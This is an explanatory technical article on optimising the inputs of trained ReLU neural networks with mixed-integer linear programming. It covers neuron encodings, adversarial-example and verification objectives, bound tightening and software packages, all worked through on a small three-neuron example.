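# Finding the extreme inputs of a trained neural network with mixed-integer optimisation

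## What it means to optimise the input of a trained network

A trained neural network is a fixed mathematical function that turns a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the settings of a machine, into one or more output numbers. Optimising its input means searching all permitted inputs for the one that makes a chosen quantity, usually an output or a difference between two outputs, as large or as small as possible. For networks built from rectified linear units, a very common type, the search can be written exactly as a mixed-integer linear program, for which mature general-purpose solvers exist. Given enough time, the solver returns an input and a proof that no other permitted input does better.

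*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Tsay, 2026) describes the task as computing the extreme cases of a trained model. Some users test the network by looking for inputs that produce wrong or dangerous outputs. Others use the network as a surrogate, a stand-in for a function that is unknown or hard to evaluate, and look for the input with the best predicted result. Tsay lists process design, energy systems and planning among the engineering uses.

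### A small ReLU network

A feedforward network consists of layers of neurons, and numbers pass through the layers in one direction. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its own weights, then adds the products and a constant, its bias, to get its pre-activation. It applies an activation function to the pre-activation and passes the result on. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the activation function ReLU(a) = max(0, a), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron is active when its output is positive and inactive when its output is zero.

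Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) show in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* that without nonlinear activation functions, a network reduces to one linear function plus a constant, however many layers it has. With ReLUs, the network is piecewise linear. Its inputs fall into linear regions, each a set of inputs that switch the same neurons on and off. Within each region the network is a linear function plus a constant, so its slope can change only at the borders between regions.

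Three neurons are enough for a working example. The network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1. These limits define the input set, the inputs that the solver may choose from; in other problems the input set may also include linear constraints such as x1 + x2 ≤ 1. The neurons compute:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- h3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 0.5)

The task is to maximise 2·h3 − x1. Since h1 and h2 cannot both be positive, their sum is the distance between x1 and x2, and h3 measures how far that distance exceeds 0.5. The objective is therefore high when x1 and x2 are far apart and x1 is small.

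### What varies and what stays fixed

Training uses example inputs paired with their correct outputs. An algorithm adjusts the network's weights and biases to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. Huchette and colleagues explain that the usual algorithms use the gradient of the loss to take many small steps, and generally don't guarantee finding the best possible weights. Fang and Serra (2026), in *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks*, contrast training, where the inputs are fixed and the parameters change, with optimisation over a trained network, where the parameters are fixed and the inputs change.

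The mathematics is easier with the weights fixed and the input unknown than it is during training. In training, the pre-activation of h3 is v1·h1 + v2·h2 + c, where v1 and v2 are weights still to be found. The value of h1 is also unknown, because it depends on first-layer weights that are still to be found. The term v1·h1 is therefore bilinear, meaning that it is linear in either factor when the other is fixed, but not when both vary. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, give this as the reason their model does not suit training. Only the first layer avoids the problem, because its weights multiply known inputs.

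After training, v1 = v2 = 1 and c = −0.5, so the pre-activation of h3 is h1 + h2 − 0.5. This is linear in h1 and h2, the only quantities in it that can still vary. Every weighted sum in a trained network is linear in the same way, because its weights and bias are fixed. Only the ReLU, which has two cases, still has to be modelled.

Fischetti and Jo draw a second contrast, about overfitting. In training, a model that fits its examples too closely picks up their quirks and does badly on new data, so proven optimality is a poor goal. When the weights are fixed and the input varies, they write, overfitting the given network is "a desired property". The search is meant to exploit whatever peculiarities the network has. This is clearly right when testing the network but riskier when using it as a surrogate, because an input that exploits the surrogate's errors may turn out badly in reality.

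### Linear programs with yes/no variables

A linear program is the problem of maximising or minimising a linear objective subject to linear constraints. Solvers handle even large linear programs efficiently. A mixed-integer linear program, or MILP, is a linear program in which some of the variables must be integers. Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, write it as maximising aᵀx + bᵀw subject to Ax + Bw ≤ c, where x has real entries and w has integer entries. For a ReLU network, the integer variables are activation variables, one per neuron, each equal to 1 when its neuron is active and 0 when it is not. A few linear constraints link each activation variable to its neuron's output.

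MILPs are NP-hard, and every known algorithm for solving them can take exponential time in the worst case. A better encoding is unlikely to remove this difficulty because, as Dutta and colleagues note, proving even simple properties of neural networks is NP-complete.

Optimising the input might take a long time because n neurons can be switched on and off in 2ⁿ ways, so 24 neurons allow nearly 17 million patterns. Many of these patterns never occur. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) cites a classical result that one layer of n neurons with d inputs has at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) linear regions, where C(n,s) is the number of ways to choose s items out of n. For five neurons and two inputs, this bound is 16 regions, compared with 32 patterns, and an example network of this size in Fang and Serra's tutorial has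 12 regions. But when a layer has more inputs than neurons, as is often the case with images, the bound is 2ⁿ.

Solvers avoid most of these cases by using the linear relaxation, an easier problem in which each binary variable can take any value between 0 and 1, making it an ordinary linear program. The relaxation allows every solution that the MILP allows, and others, so when maximising, its optimum is an upper limit on the MILP's optimum. If the limit for a group of patterns is below a value already achieved, the solver can discard the whole group without checking each pattern.

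The incumbent is the best valid input found so far, and its objective value is a lower bound on the maximum. The proven bound is a value that the solver has shown no input can exceed. The difference between the two values is the gap, and a gap of zero means that the incumbent is optimal. In the example, the input (1, 0) gives h3 = 0.5 and an objective value of 0, so it can serve as a first incumbent. Bounding each neuron separately gives a crude upper bound. Since h1 and h2 are each at most 1, h3 is at most 1.5 and the objective is at most 3. The gap is then 3, and if the search stopped here, we would still know that the maximum lies between 0 and 3.

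An incumbent is easy to find in this kind of problem. Fischetti and Jo observe that any permitted input, even a random one, extends to a complete valid solution once the network has computed its outputs, whereas in many other MILPs of similar form finding a valid solution is itself hard. An incumbent is no longer as easy to find if the user also imposes conditions on the outputs, because a random input may produce outputs that violate them.

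### Where gradient ascent stops

The obvious alternative to a MILP is gradient ascent, which starts at some input, computes the direction in which the objective rises fastest, takes a small step that way without leaving the input set, and repeats. It is fast and works on very large networks, but it can fail on the example in two ways.

From (0.9, 0.1) the objective starts at −0.3. Here h1 and h3 are active and the objective equals x1 − 2·x2 − 1, so ascent raises x1 and lowers x2 until it reaches the corner (1, 0), where the value is 0. Every small step away from that corner lowers the value. On the straight line from (1, 0) to the opposite corner (0, 1), the value falls to −0.75 before it rises, so ascent cannot follow that line.

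From (0.3, 0.4) the objective also starts at −0.3, but the two inputs are so close together that h3 is inactive and the objective is just −x1. Ascent lowers x1 to 0 and stops at (0, 0.4), again with value 0. Raising x2 by more than 0.1 would activate h3 and increase the objective, but the gradient doesn't show this because a smaller increase changes nothing. Fischetti and Jo had the same problem on a real network, where their preliminary gradient-based search for inputs that excite a given neuron often failed to find any with an output above zero.

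The network is small enough to check by hand. Three formulas cover the whole square, and the best input in each part is the solution to a linear program.

| Part of the input set | Objective there | Best input | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 exceeds x2 by at least 0.5 | x1 − 2·x2 − 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| x1 and x2 differ by at most 0.5 | −x1 | (0, x2), any x2 up to 0.5 | 0 |
| x2 exceeds x1 by at least 0.5 | 2·x2 − 3·x1 − 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |

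The maximum is 1, at (0, 1). This can be confirmed without the table. Two numbers between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1, so h3 is at most 0.5 and 2·h3 is at most 1, and subtracting x1 cannot raise the total. An exact search finds this better input and proves that no other input gives a higher output, neither of which gradient ascent did here.

Restarting gradient ascent from random points would soon find (0, 1), since every start with x2 above 0.5 leads there if the steps are small. But no number of restarts would prove that no other input gives a higher output. For safety questions, this lack of proof matters more than the missed input. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, make the point about adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a network gives a wrong answer. Researchers had repeatedly published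 defences that withstood the known heuristic attacks, but this did not rule out other adversarial examples, and new attacks later broke many of the defences.

The two methods also combine well. Dutta and colleagues run gradient ascent until it stalls, then use a MILP solver to check whether any permitted input beats the current value by at least a small tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1 and ascent has stalled at (1, 0), where the value is 0. The solver looks for an input with a value of at least 0.1 and might return (0, 0.6), where the value is 0.2. Ascent resumes from there and climbs to (0, 1), where the value is 1. The solver then finds that no input reaches 1.1, so 1.1 is a guaranteed upper limit, within 0.1 of the true maximum. The procedure must end because each round before the last raises the value by at least the tolerance.

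### Best cases and worst cases

A maximum can be the best case, as with predicted profit, or the worst case, as with the predicted overload of a power line. The same method finds minima, because the smallest value of a quantity is minus the largest value of its negative. To minimise 2·h3 − x1, one maximises x1 − 2·h3 over the same inputs and with the same constraints. The maximum is 1, reached at (1, 1) among other points, so the minimum of the original objective is −1. Together the two searches show that the objective lies between −1 and 1 on the input set and reaches both values.

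### Origins in 2017

Several groups arrived at this kind of encoding within months of one another, most of them for verification, which means proving that a network's outputs satisfy a stated property. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, sought the largest input disturbance that a classifier tolerates. A month later, Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, asked whether a network can produce a given output, such as one that would reveal a bug. Dutta and colleagues wanted a guaranteed range for the output of a controller or classifier. Tjeng and colleagues wanted the exact share of test images on which no small perturbation can fool a classifier, and Serra and colleagues wanted to count a network's linear regions.

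In *Nonlinear Hybrid Planning with Deep Net Learned Transition Models*, also from 2017, Say, Wu and colleagues instead used optimisation for planning. They trained networks to predict how reservoirs, heated rooms and a moving agent respond to actions, then fixed the weights and used a solver to choose the actions. The plans were optimal for the learned networks, but not necessarily for the real systems. Fang and Serra credit Say's and Cheng's groups with the first uses of neural networks inside mathematical optimisation models, and trace the idea back to 2011 work by Bartolini and others in constraint programming, a related technique for discrete problems.

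Fischetti and Jo's paper was the last in this sequence, appearing in December 2017 and then in the journal *Constraints* the following year. By then they had learned of the model by Serra and colleagues, and they did not claim theirs as new. But they stated the task in its general form, as computing the best possible input to a fixed network under any linear objective. That objective may combine the outputs of neurons in any layer with the inputs, as 2·h3 − x1 does.

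## Writing the network and the question as linear constraints

A MILP solver accepts only linear constraints, and the ReLU function h = max(0, a) is not linear. But four linear inequalities and one binary variable describe it exactly, so a user can encode a ReLU network for the solver one neuron at a time. The question about the network, such as which small change to an image alters its label, becomes an objective and usually a few more constraints.

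### One neuron as four inequalities

Let a be a neuron's pre-activation and h its output. Let L and U be its neuron bounds, numbers between which a lies for every permitted input; the next section explains how to compute them. If L is at least 0, the neuron is always active and h = a. If U is at most 0, it is always inactive and h = 0. Only the remaining case, with L negative and U positive, needs an activation variable z. The encoding is:

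- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ a
- h ≤ a − L(1 − z)
- h ≤ U·z

When z = 1, the third line becomes h ≤ a, which together with the second gives h = a. This requires a ≥ 0, because h cannot be negative. The fourth line becomes h ≤ U, which always holds. When z = 0, the fourth line becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0, and the second line then requires a ≤ 0. The third line becomes h ≤ a − L, which holds because a is never below L. In both cases h = max(0, a).

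L and U are "big-M" constants here, large enough that a constraint has no effect when the binary variable switches it off. Aftabi, Moradi and Mahroo (2024), in *Feed-Forward Neural Networks as a Mixed-Integer Program*, use the same four inequalities but replace both −L and U with a single constant M, the larger of the two. The formulation with two separate constants is never looser and often tighter.

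A bound that is too narrow gives wrong answers. In the running example, the pre-activation of h2 is x2 − x1, which can reach 1. If someone enters U = 0.4 by mistake, the constraints h2 ≥ x2 − x1 and h2 ≤ 0.4 exclude every input where x2 exceeds x1 by more than 0.4, including the best one, (0, 1). The solver would report a maximum of 0, with a proof, although the true maximum is 1.

Bounds that are too wide leave the answer correct but weaken the linear relaxation. Fang and Serra give the example of a neuron with an upper bound of 1,000, where the relaxation allows an output of 1 with z = 0.001. Such a small z gives the solver almost no guidance on whether the neuron is active. Even the best bounds leave the relaxation inexact. With L = −1, U = 1 and a = 0, it allows z = 0.5 and h = 0.5, while the true output is 0.

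### The split form and indicator constraints

Another common encoding splits the pre-activation into a positive and a negative part, a = h − s, with h and s both nonnegative. If a = −0.3, the intended values are h = 0 and s = 0.3. But h = 5 and s = 5.3 also satisfy the equation because, as Fischetti and Jo point out, one can add any amount to both. In the running example this would make the maximum infinite, since h2 could grow without limit and raise h3 with it. Penalising h + s in the objective doesn't solve the problem, because it would favour inputs with small pre-activations and so change the question.

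What is missing is the rule that h or s must be zero. The equation h·s = 0 expresses it but is not linear. The activation variable expresses it through two indicator constraints, which are if-then rules that many solvers accept directly:

- if z = 1, then s ≤ 0
- if z = 0, then h ≤ 0

In Fischetti and Jo's model, the two values of z have the opposite meanings. Some solvers also accept the rule as a special ordered set, a list of variables of which at most one can be nonzero.

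With finite neuron bounds, the indicator constraints become s ≤ −L(1 − z) and h ≤ U·z. Substituting h − a for s turns s ≥ 0 into h ≥ a and s ≤ −L(1 − z) into h ≤ a − L(1 − z). This gives the same four inequalities as before, so the two encodings are equivalent, and with the same bounds their linear relaxations are equally tight.

In practice they differ in whether the user has to supply the bounds. With indicator constraints the solver can derive them, which avoids mistakes like the 0.4 above. But Fischetti and Jo found that the solver's bounds can be rather inaccurate, and they did much better by computing their own beforehand.

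### The complete system for the example

In the running example, the pre-activations of h1 and h2 lie between −1 and 1. Since h1 and h2 are each between 0 and 1, the pre-activation of h3 lies between −0.5 and 1.5. The whole problem is to maximise 2·h3 − x1 subject to:

- 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
- h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ x1 − x2, h1 ≤ x1 − x2 + (1 − z1), h1 ≤ z1
- h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ x2 − x1, h2 ≤ x2 − x1 + (1 − z2), h2 ≤ z2
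- h3 ≥ 0, h3 ≥ h1 + h2 − 0.5, h3 ≤ h1 + h2 − 0.5 + 0.5(1 − z3), h3 ≤ 1.5·z3
- z1, z2 and z3 are each 0 or 1

The problem has eight variables, three of them binary, and no variable multiplies another. At the best input, (0, 1), the solution is h1 = 0, h2 = 1 and h3 = 0.5, with z1 = 0 and z2 = z3 = 1. A larger network needs the same group of inequalities for each ReLU. Its output layer usually has no activation function, in which case each output needs only one equation.

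The constraints h ≥ 0 and h ≥ a stop h from being too small, so the binary variables are needed only to stop it from being too large. They are unnecessary when raising any h cannot improve the objective, as when one minimises 2·h3 − x1. Raising h3 increases this objective, and h1 and h2 enter h3 with positive weights, so raising them cannot reduce it. A linear program with only the lower limits on h1, h2 and h3 therefore finds the correct minimum of −1. Maximising the same objective under these constraints would give no finite optimum.

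Some researchers design networks to have this property for any input, usually by keeping all weights after the first layer nonnegative. The output is then a convex function of the input, so the network is called input convex. *MathOptAI.jl v1.0 is released* (Dowson, Kof and Parker, 2026) describes a software library that supports such networks by replacing the equation y = network(x) with the inequality y ≥ network(x). This simplification suits minimisation, but only where a convex function fits the data well enough.

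### Why a starting solution is free

Choosing the input fixes the rest of the system, one layer at a time. The input determines the first pre-activations, the inequalities leave one possible value for each output in that layer, and these outputs determine the next pre-activations. Fischetti and Jo note an exception when a pre-activation is exactly zero, because z can then take either value. This doesn't affect the network's outputs, since h is zero either way. At the input (0.5, 0.5), the first two pre-activations are zero, so z1 and z2 are free, while the third is −0.5, which forces z3 = 0.

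Any permitted input can therefore supply a first incumbent. For (1, 0), the incumbent used earlier, the activation variables are z1 = z3 = 1 and z2 = 0. Gradient ascent may find a better starting input, and Fischetti and Jo suggest combining it with MILP heuristics that search near a known solution. Choosing the activation variables first can violate the constraints. With z1 = z2 = 0 and z3 = 1, for instance, h1 and h2 must be zero, so the pre-activation of h3 is −0.5, but z3 = 1 requires it to be at least 0.

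These properties also help to find errors in the code. If the input set is not empty and there are no conditions on the outputs, the model must have a solution. If the solver reports that there is none, this points to a mistake, most likely a bound that is too narrow. A more sensitive test is to fix the input at several known examples and compare the model's outputs with the network's. Fixing the input at (0, 1) would expose the mistaken bound of 0.4, because the model would then have no solution.

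### Pooling, convolution and other exact layers

Image networks often contain pooling layers, which summarise small groups of neurons. Average pooling takes the mean of a group, which is already linear. Max pooling takes the largest value and needs a binary variable δi for each member of the group. For y = max(y1, …, yk), the encoding given by Aftabi and colleagues amounts to:

- y ≥ yi for every i
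- y ≤ yi + (Umax − Li)(1 − δi) for every i
- δ1 + … + δk = 1

Li is a lower bound on yi, and Umax is the largest of the upper bounds. Exactly one δi equals 1, and for that member the first two lines give y = yi. The first line also ensures that no other member is larger. For the other members, the second line always holds because y is at most Umax and yi is at least Li. A pool of four pixels needs four binary variables. For two values, a single ReLU is enough, since max(u, v) = v + ReLU(u − v).

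A convolutional layer applies a filter, a small set of weights, at many positions in an image. Each position acts as a separate neuron that has the filter's weights for nearby pixels and zero weights elsewhere, so the same encoding applies. However, Fang and Serra warn that the layer's compact description makes it easy to underestimate how large the MILP becomes. A 3 × 3 filter has nine weights and a bias, but it fits in 26 × 26 = 676 positions on a 28 × 28 pixel image. With 32 filters, the layer has 21,632 ReLUs, each of which may need its own binary variable.

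Leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small constant ε, such as 0.01, instead of replacing them with zero. In the split form its output is h − ε·s, with the same constraints on h, s and z as before. Huchette and colleagues list several other piecewise linear activation functions, including the hard tanh, which limits a value to the range from −1 to 1. It equals −1 + ReLU(a + 1) − ReLU(a − 1), so two binary variables are enough. Skip connections, which pass a layer's output directly to a much later layer, only add terms to a weighted sum.

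Batch normalisation rescales a neuron's values by subtracting a mean m, dividing by a standard deviation d, multiplying by a learned factor g and adding a learned constant c. During training, m and d come from the current batch of examples, but after training they are fixed numbers, so the operation is linear. One can then merge the operation into the preceding layer by multiplying the weights by g/d and changing the bias b to g(b − m)/d + c. Layer normalisation instead computes its mean and standard deviation from each input, so it divides one varying quantity by another, which is not linear.

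### Layers that are not piecewise linear

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−a)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It is curved, so no finite number of linear pieces reproduces it exactly. The same is true of GELU and SiLU, smooth relatives of ReLU that are common in generative models. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, add a further difficulty because the equations of their attention layers contain products of variables as well as exponentials. An attention layer first multiplies pairs of quantities that both depend on the input to obtain scores. Softmax then converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1 by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Finally, the layer multiplies these weights by other quantities that depend on the input.

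For a surrogate, the easiest solution is to train a ReLU network from the start. Fang and Serra recommend this because a surrogate is meant to make the optimisation problem easier. It does not help someone testing an existing network with curved activation functions, who can instead replace each curve with a series of straight segments and use binary variables to select the segment. The solver's answer is then exact for the approximate network, but a guarantee about the original also requires a limit on the approximation error, which can grow as it passes through later layers.

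Nonlinear solvers avoid the approximation. A global solver encloses each curved function between simpler convex ones and divides the input set until the remaining gap is small. This still gives a proof, but generally takes more work. Fang and Serra mention the solver MAiNGO, with the package MeLOn to supply the network. A local solver is faster and can handle larger networks, but like gradient ascent, it may stop at an input that is best only in its neighbourhood.

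For very large networks, Dowson and colleagues use an extreme version of the local approach, which they call a gray-box formulation. The solver receives only the network's outputs and derivatives at the points it evaluates, and a graphics processor can compute them. Because the optimisation model omits the network's internal equations, the solver cannot derive a proven bound.

### From a question to an objective

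Maximising a neuron's output finds the input that most excites it, and only the layers before that neuron need to be in the model. Maximising the pre-activation is often better. If the neuron is inactive for every permitted input, its output is always zero, but its largest pre-activation still shows how close it comes to being active. The objective can also include the activation variables, for example to find the input that activates the most neurons in a layer.

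Sometimes the aim is to bring the output y close to a target t instead of making it as large or small as possible. One then adds a variable d with d ≥ y − t and d ≥ t − y, and minimises d. At the optimum, d equals the distance between the output and the target.

A classifier has one output per class and chooses the class with the largest output. To check whether class j can have a larger output than the correct class i, the solver maximises yj − yi over the input set. If the maximum is negative, no permitted input gives j the larger output. If it is positive, the solver returns an input that does.

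If any wrong class will do, one can solve a separate problem for each wrong class (nine for ten digits) and stop at the first success. Alternatively, one can add a single variable t and, for each wrong class j, a binary variable δj, then maximise t subject to t ≤ yj − yi + Mj(1 − δj) for every j, with exactly one δj equal to 1. Mj must be large enough that the constraint has no effect when δj = 0. The separate problems are smaller and can run in parallel, but the combined problem lets the solver use a good result for one class to rule out others. Minimising the largest of several outputs needs no extra binaries, because one can simply minimise t subject to t ≥ yj for every j.

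Another approach is to require the wrong answer and minimise the change to the input. Fischetti and Jo do this for digit images, and require the chosen wrong class's output to be at least 1.2 times as large as any other. Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya (2019) point out in *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* that such a requirement narrows the search. An input where the wrong class leads by only 10 per cent fools the classifier but violates the constraint, so adversarial examples may exist even if this model has no solution. A factor is also unreliable if outputs can be negative, because −1.1 is more than 1.2 times −1 even though it is smaller than −1. A fixed margin, such as yj ≥ yi + 0.1, works with negative outputs but can still exclude adversarial examples.

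The two approaches usually give different inputs. The image with the largest lead for the wrong class may have changed as much as the limit allows, even though a much smaller change would have fooled the classifier.

### Limits on how far the input may change

Let r be a reference input, such as a correctly classified image, with entries rj. The simplest limit, called L∞, allows each entry to change by at most ε. It requires no new variables because it only narrows each entry's range to between rj − ε and rj + ε.

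The L1 limit applies to the sum of the sizes of all the changes. For each entry j, we add a variable dj with dj ≥ xj − rj and dj ≥ rj − xj, so that dj is at least the size of the change. We then require the sum of the dj to be at most the budget. To find the smallest total change instead, we minimise this sum.

Limiting how many entries change requires a binary variable cj for each entry. If xj can range from lj to uj, the constraint is (lj − rj)cj ≤ xj − rj ≤ (uj − rj)cj. This forces xj to equal rj when cj = 0 and allows the full range when cj = 1. The sum of the cj must be at most k. For an image of 28 × 28 pixels, this adds 784 binary variables, often far more than the number of ReLUs in a small network. Gambella and colleagues describe a similar method for choosing a few variables in a regression.

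In the running example, with the reference input (0.5, 0.5), the three limits give different answers. Without any limit the best value is 1.

| Limit on the change | Constraints | Best input | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entry by more than 0.2 (L∞) | 0.3 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.7 and 0.3 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.7 | (0.3, 0.5) | −0.3 |
| At most 0.4 in total (L1) | d1 + d2 ≤ 0.4 | (0.1, 0.5) | −0.1 |
| At most one entry | c1 + c2 ≤ 1 | (0, 0.5) | 0 |

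The choice of limit also affects what the changes look like. When Fischetti and Jo minimised the total change to digit images, altering two or three pixels was often enough to make their small network misclassify them. More pixels had to change once they also capped the change to each pixel at 0.2. Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes, is not linear and needs a solver that accepts quadratic constraints.

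### Categories, whole numbers and fixed inputs

Some inputs are choices from a list. Fang and Serra use the example of a firm that divides an advertising budget among eight channels and picks one of five social media platforms. The network receives the platform as five numbers, one equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The optimisation model makes these five inputs binary and requires them to sum to 1. Without these constraints, the solver could choose half of one platform and half of another, which has no meaning and did not appear in the training data. Similarly, the model uses integer variables for quantities such as the number of machines.

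The network's inputs also include the product's price, last month's sales and a competitor's budget, which the firm cannot choose, so the optimisation model fixes them at their observed values. The spending limit is one more linear constraint. If the training code rescaled the inputs, the optimisation model must rescale them too, which takes one linear equation per input. Users of surrogates often also constrain the input to stay near the training data, as discussed in a later section.

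### When a final sigmoid or softmax can be dropped

Many networks end with a sigmoid or a softmax that turns raw scores into probabilities. The sigmoid increases with its score g, so the input with the highest score also has the highest probability, and one can maximise g instead. A limit on the probability also becomes a linear constraint, because a probability is at most p exactly when g ≤ ln(p/(1 − p)). For example, a limit of 0.8 becomes g ≤ 1.39. Fang and Serra describe this conversion in their tutorial but print the inequality in the wrong direction.

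Softmax keeps the order of the scores for any single input, so the scores alone determine which class is most probable. A bound on the ratio of two class probabilities is also linear in the scores. For example, class j is at least twice as probable as class i when gj − gi ≥ ln 2, or about 0.69.

Maximising the probability of one class is different, because that probability depends on all the scores. Suppose there are two classes, and one input has scores (3, 3) and another (2, 0). The first input has the higher score for class 1 but gives it a probability of only 0.5, compared with 0.88 for the second. With two classes, one can maximise the difference g1 − g2, which determines the probability, but with more classes no single difference determines it. A linear condition can still guarantee a given probability. For example, if there are k classes and the score of class j exceeds each of the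 others by at least ln(k − 1), the probability of class j is at least 0.5. For ten classes, the required lead is about 2.2. Some inputs reach a probability of 0.5 without meeting this condition.

The sigmoid must stay in the model when the objective adds another term to the probability. Suppose a network predicts whether a customer will accept an offer, and the seller wants to maximise the probability minus the cost of a discount. Without a discount, the score is 0 and the probability is 0.5. With a discount that costs 0.6, the score is 4 and the probability is 0.98. The objective is then 0.5 without the discount and 0.38 with it, so the seller does better without it. Using scores in place of probabilities would give 0 and 3.4, which would wrongly make the discount the better choice.

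One remedy is to approximate this sigmoid with straight segments, which adds few binary variables because there is only one curve. Another is to require the probability to be at least 0.5, then 0.6 and so on, minimise the cost each time, and compare the results. Each of these problems is an ordinary MILP.

### Software that writes the constraints

Several packages read a trained network and generate its constraints. The table compares four of them and is based mainly on Gurobi's *Supported Regression models*, OMLT's *Neural Network Formulations*, PySCIPOpt-ML's *Supported ML Models* and MathOptAI.jl's *PyTorch*. PyTorch, Keras, Flux, Lux and scikit-learn are libraries for training models, and ONNX is a file format for exchanging them.

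| Package | Reads networks from | Layers | Solvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi Machine Learning | scikit-learn, Keras, PyTorch, ONNX | Dense layers and ReLU | Gurobi |
| OMLT | Keras, ONNX | Dense and convolutional layers; ReLU and smooth activation functions | Those available through Pyomo |
| PySCIPOpt-ML | scikit-learn, PyTorch, Keras, ONNX | Five layer types for PyTorch, Keras and ONNX | SCIP |
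| MathOptAI.jl | Flux, Lux, PyTorch | For PyTorch: dense, convolution, average and max pooling, ReLU, leaky ReLU, and curved functions such as sigmoid, GELU and softmax | Those available through JuMP |

Gurobi is a commercial solver, and SCIP is an open-source one. Pyomo (in Python) and JuMP (in Julia) are modelling languages that can pass a problem to many solvers. Users of Gurobi's package must first rewrite any convolution or batch normalisation in their network as dense layers.

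OMLT can encode ReLUs in several ways, including big-M, a complementarity form that uses the product rule h·s = 0, and a partition form, which is one of the stronger encodings discussed later. The developers' announcement, PSE Community's *OMLT*, includes network verification among its worked examples.

PySCIPOpt-ML omits a final softmax and instead sets the output of the highest-scoring class to 1 and the others to 0. This is enough to constrain which class scores highest, but it does not provide probabilities. The package does not apply this shortcut to ONNX files, and its documentation warns of a difference in performance.

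MathOptAI.jl accepts the widest range of layers, but not all of them produce a MILP. Its documentation lists the default ReLU as a nonlinear function, along with GELU, sigmoid, softmax and layer normalisation. To get a MILP, the user has to select either the ReLUBigM encoding or ReLUSOS1, which is based on special ordered sets. Parker does this in a short example that passes a PyTorch network to the open-source solver HiGHS and requires both of the network's outputs to be at least 0.9. Max pooling also has a nonlinear default and a separate big-M version.

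## Computing bounds for every neuron

Narrow neuron bounds usually make the solver much faster. Methods for finding them range from doing a few multiplications per neuron to solving two optimisation problems per neuron, so the user has to decide how much time to spend on bounds before the main search begins.

### Why wide bounds slow the solver

In the linear relaxation, where z can be a fraction, two constraints limit h from above: h ≤ a − L(1 − z) and h ≤ U·z. The first becomes stricter as z rises and the second becomes looser, so h can be largest where the two limits are equal, at z = (a − L)/(U − L). Substituting this value gives:

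h ≤ U(a − L)/(U − L)

On a graph of h against a, this limit is the straight line from (L, 0) to (U, U). The relaxation allows every point in the triangle between that line and the ReLU. The error is largest at a = 0, where the true output is 0 but the relaxation allows values up to −L·U/(U − L). This is 0.5 for bounds of −1 and 1, as found earlier, and 5 for bounds of −10 and 10.

Later layers multiply these errors by their weights and add new errors. The relaxation then gives a proven bound far above the true maximum, so the solver can discard fewer groups of activation patterns and has to split the problem into more cases.

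Very wide bounds can also cause numerical errors, as Fang and Serra warn. Solvers treat a binary variable as zero if it is within a small tolerance of zero, often 0.00001. If U is 1,000,000, the constraint h ≤ U·z then allows a supposedly inactive neuron to output up to 10.

### Interval arithmetic

The simplest common method works forwards through the network with one range per neuron. To find U, it multiplies each positive weight by the largest value of its input and each negative weight by the smallest value of its input, then adds up the results and the bias. To find L, it swaps the largest and smallest values. Applying the ReLU to both numbers gives the range of the neuron's output, which the next layer uses. The calculation takes about as long as evaluating the network twice.

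In the running example, interval arithmetic gives the third pre-activation, h1 + h2 − 0.5, a range of −0.5 to 1.5, the range used earlier. But h1 and h2 cannot both be positive, so the exact range is −0.5 to 0.5.

This error arises because interval arithmetic treats the outputs of a layer as if they could vary independently. The first layer has no such error if each input has its own range and there are no other constraints. From the second layer on, the errors compound. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (Plate, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) shows a network with ten hidden layers whose interval bounds grow exponentially with depth.

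*Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues, 2023) also tests a cruder rule that gives every neuron in a layer the same bound. The rule multiplies the largest bound in the previous layer by the largest sum of absolute weights for any neuron in the current layer, then adds the current layer's largest absolute bias. In the example, this gives 2·1 + 0 = 2 for the first layer and 2·2 + 0.5 = 4.5 for the second.

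The table shows how each set of bounds affects the relaxation of the whole problem, whose true maximum is 1.

| Bounds | First two pre-activations | Third pre-activation | Maximum of the relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One limit per layer | −2 to 2 | −4.5 to 4.5 | 6 |
| Interval arithmetic | −1 to 1 | −0.5 to 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Exact ranges | −1 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 1 |

The last two rows can be checked by hand. With bounds of −1 and 1, the relaxation requires h1 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (x2 − x1 + 1)/2. These limits sum to 1, so the third pre-activation is at most 0.5. If U = 1.5 for the third neuron, the upper line gives h3 ≤ 1.5 × (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, and the objective can reach 1.5 when x1 = 0. If U = 0.5, the same line gives h3 ≤ 0.5, and the objective can reach only 1. Since the input (0, 1) achieves this value, the solver can prove that this input is optimal without trying any values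 of z.

### Linear bound propagation

The hand calculation wrote the limits on h1 and h2 in terms of x1 and x2, which allowed x1 and x2 to cancel. Linear bound propagation does the same for a whole network. It replaces each ReLU with one straight line above it and one below, and substitutes these lines layer by layer until the bound on a neuron is a linear expression in the network's inputs. The largest value of that expression over the inputs' ranges is then easy to find.

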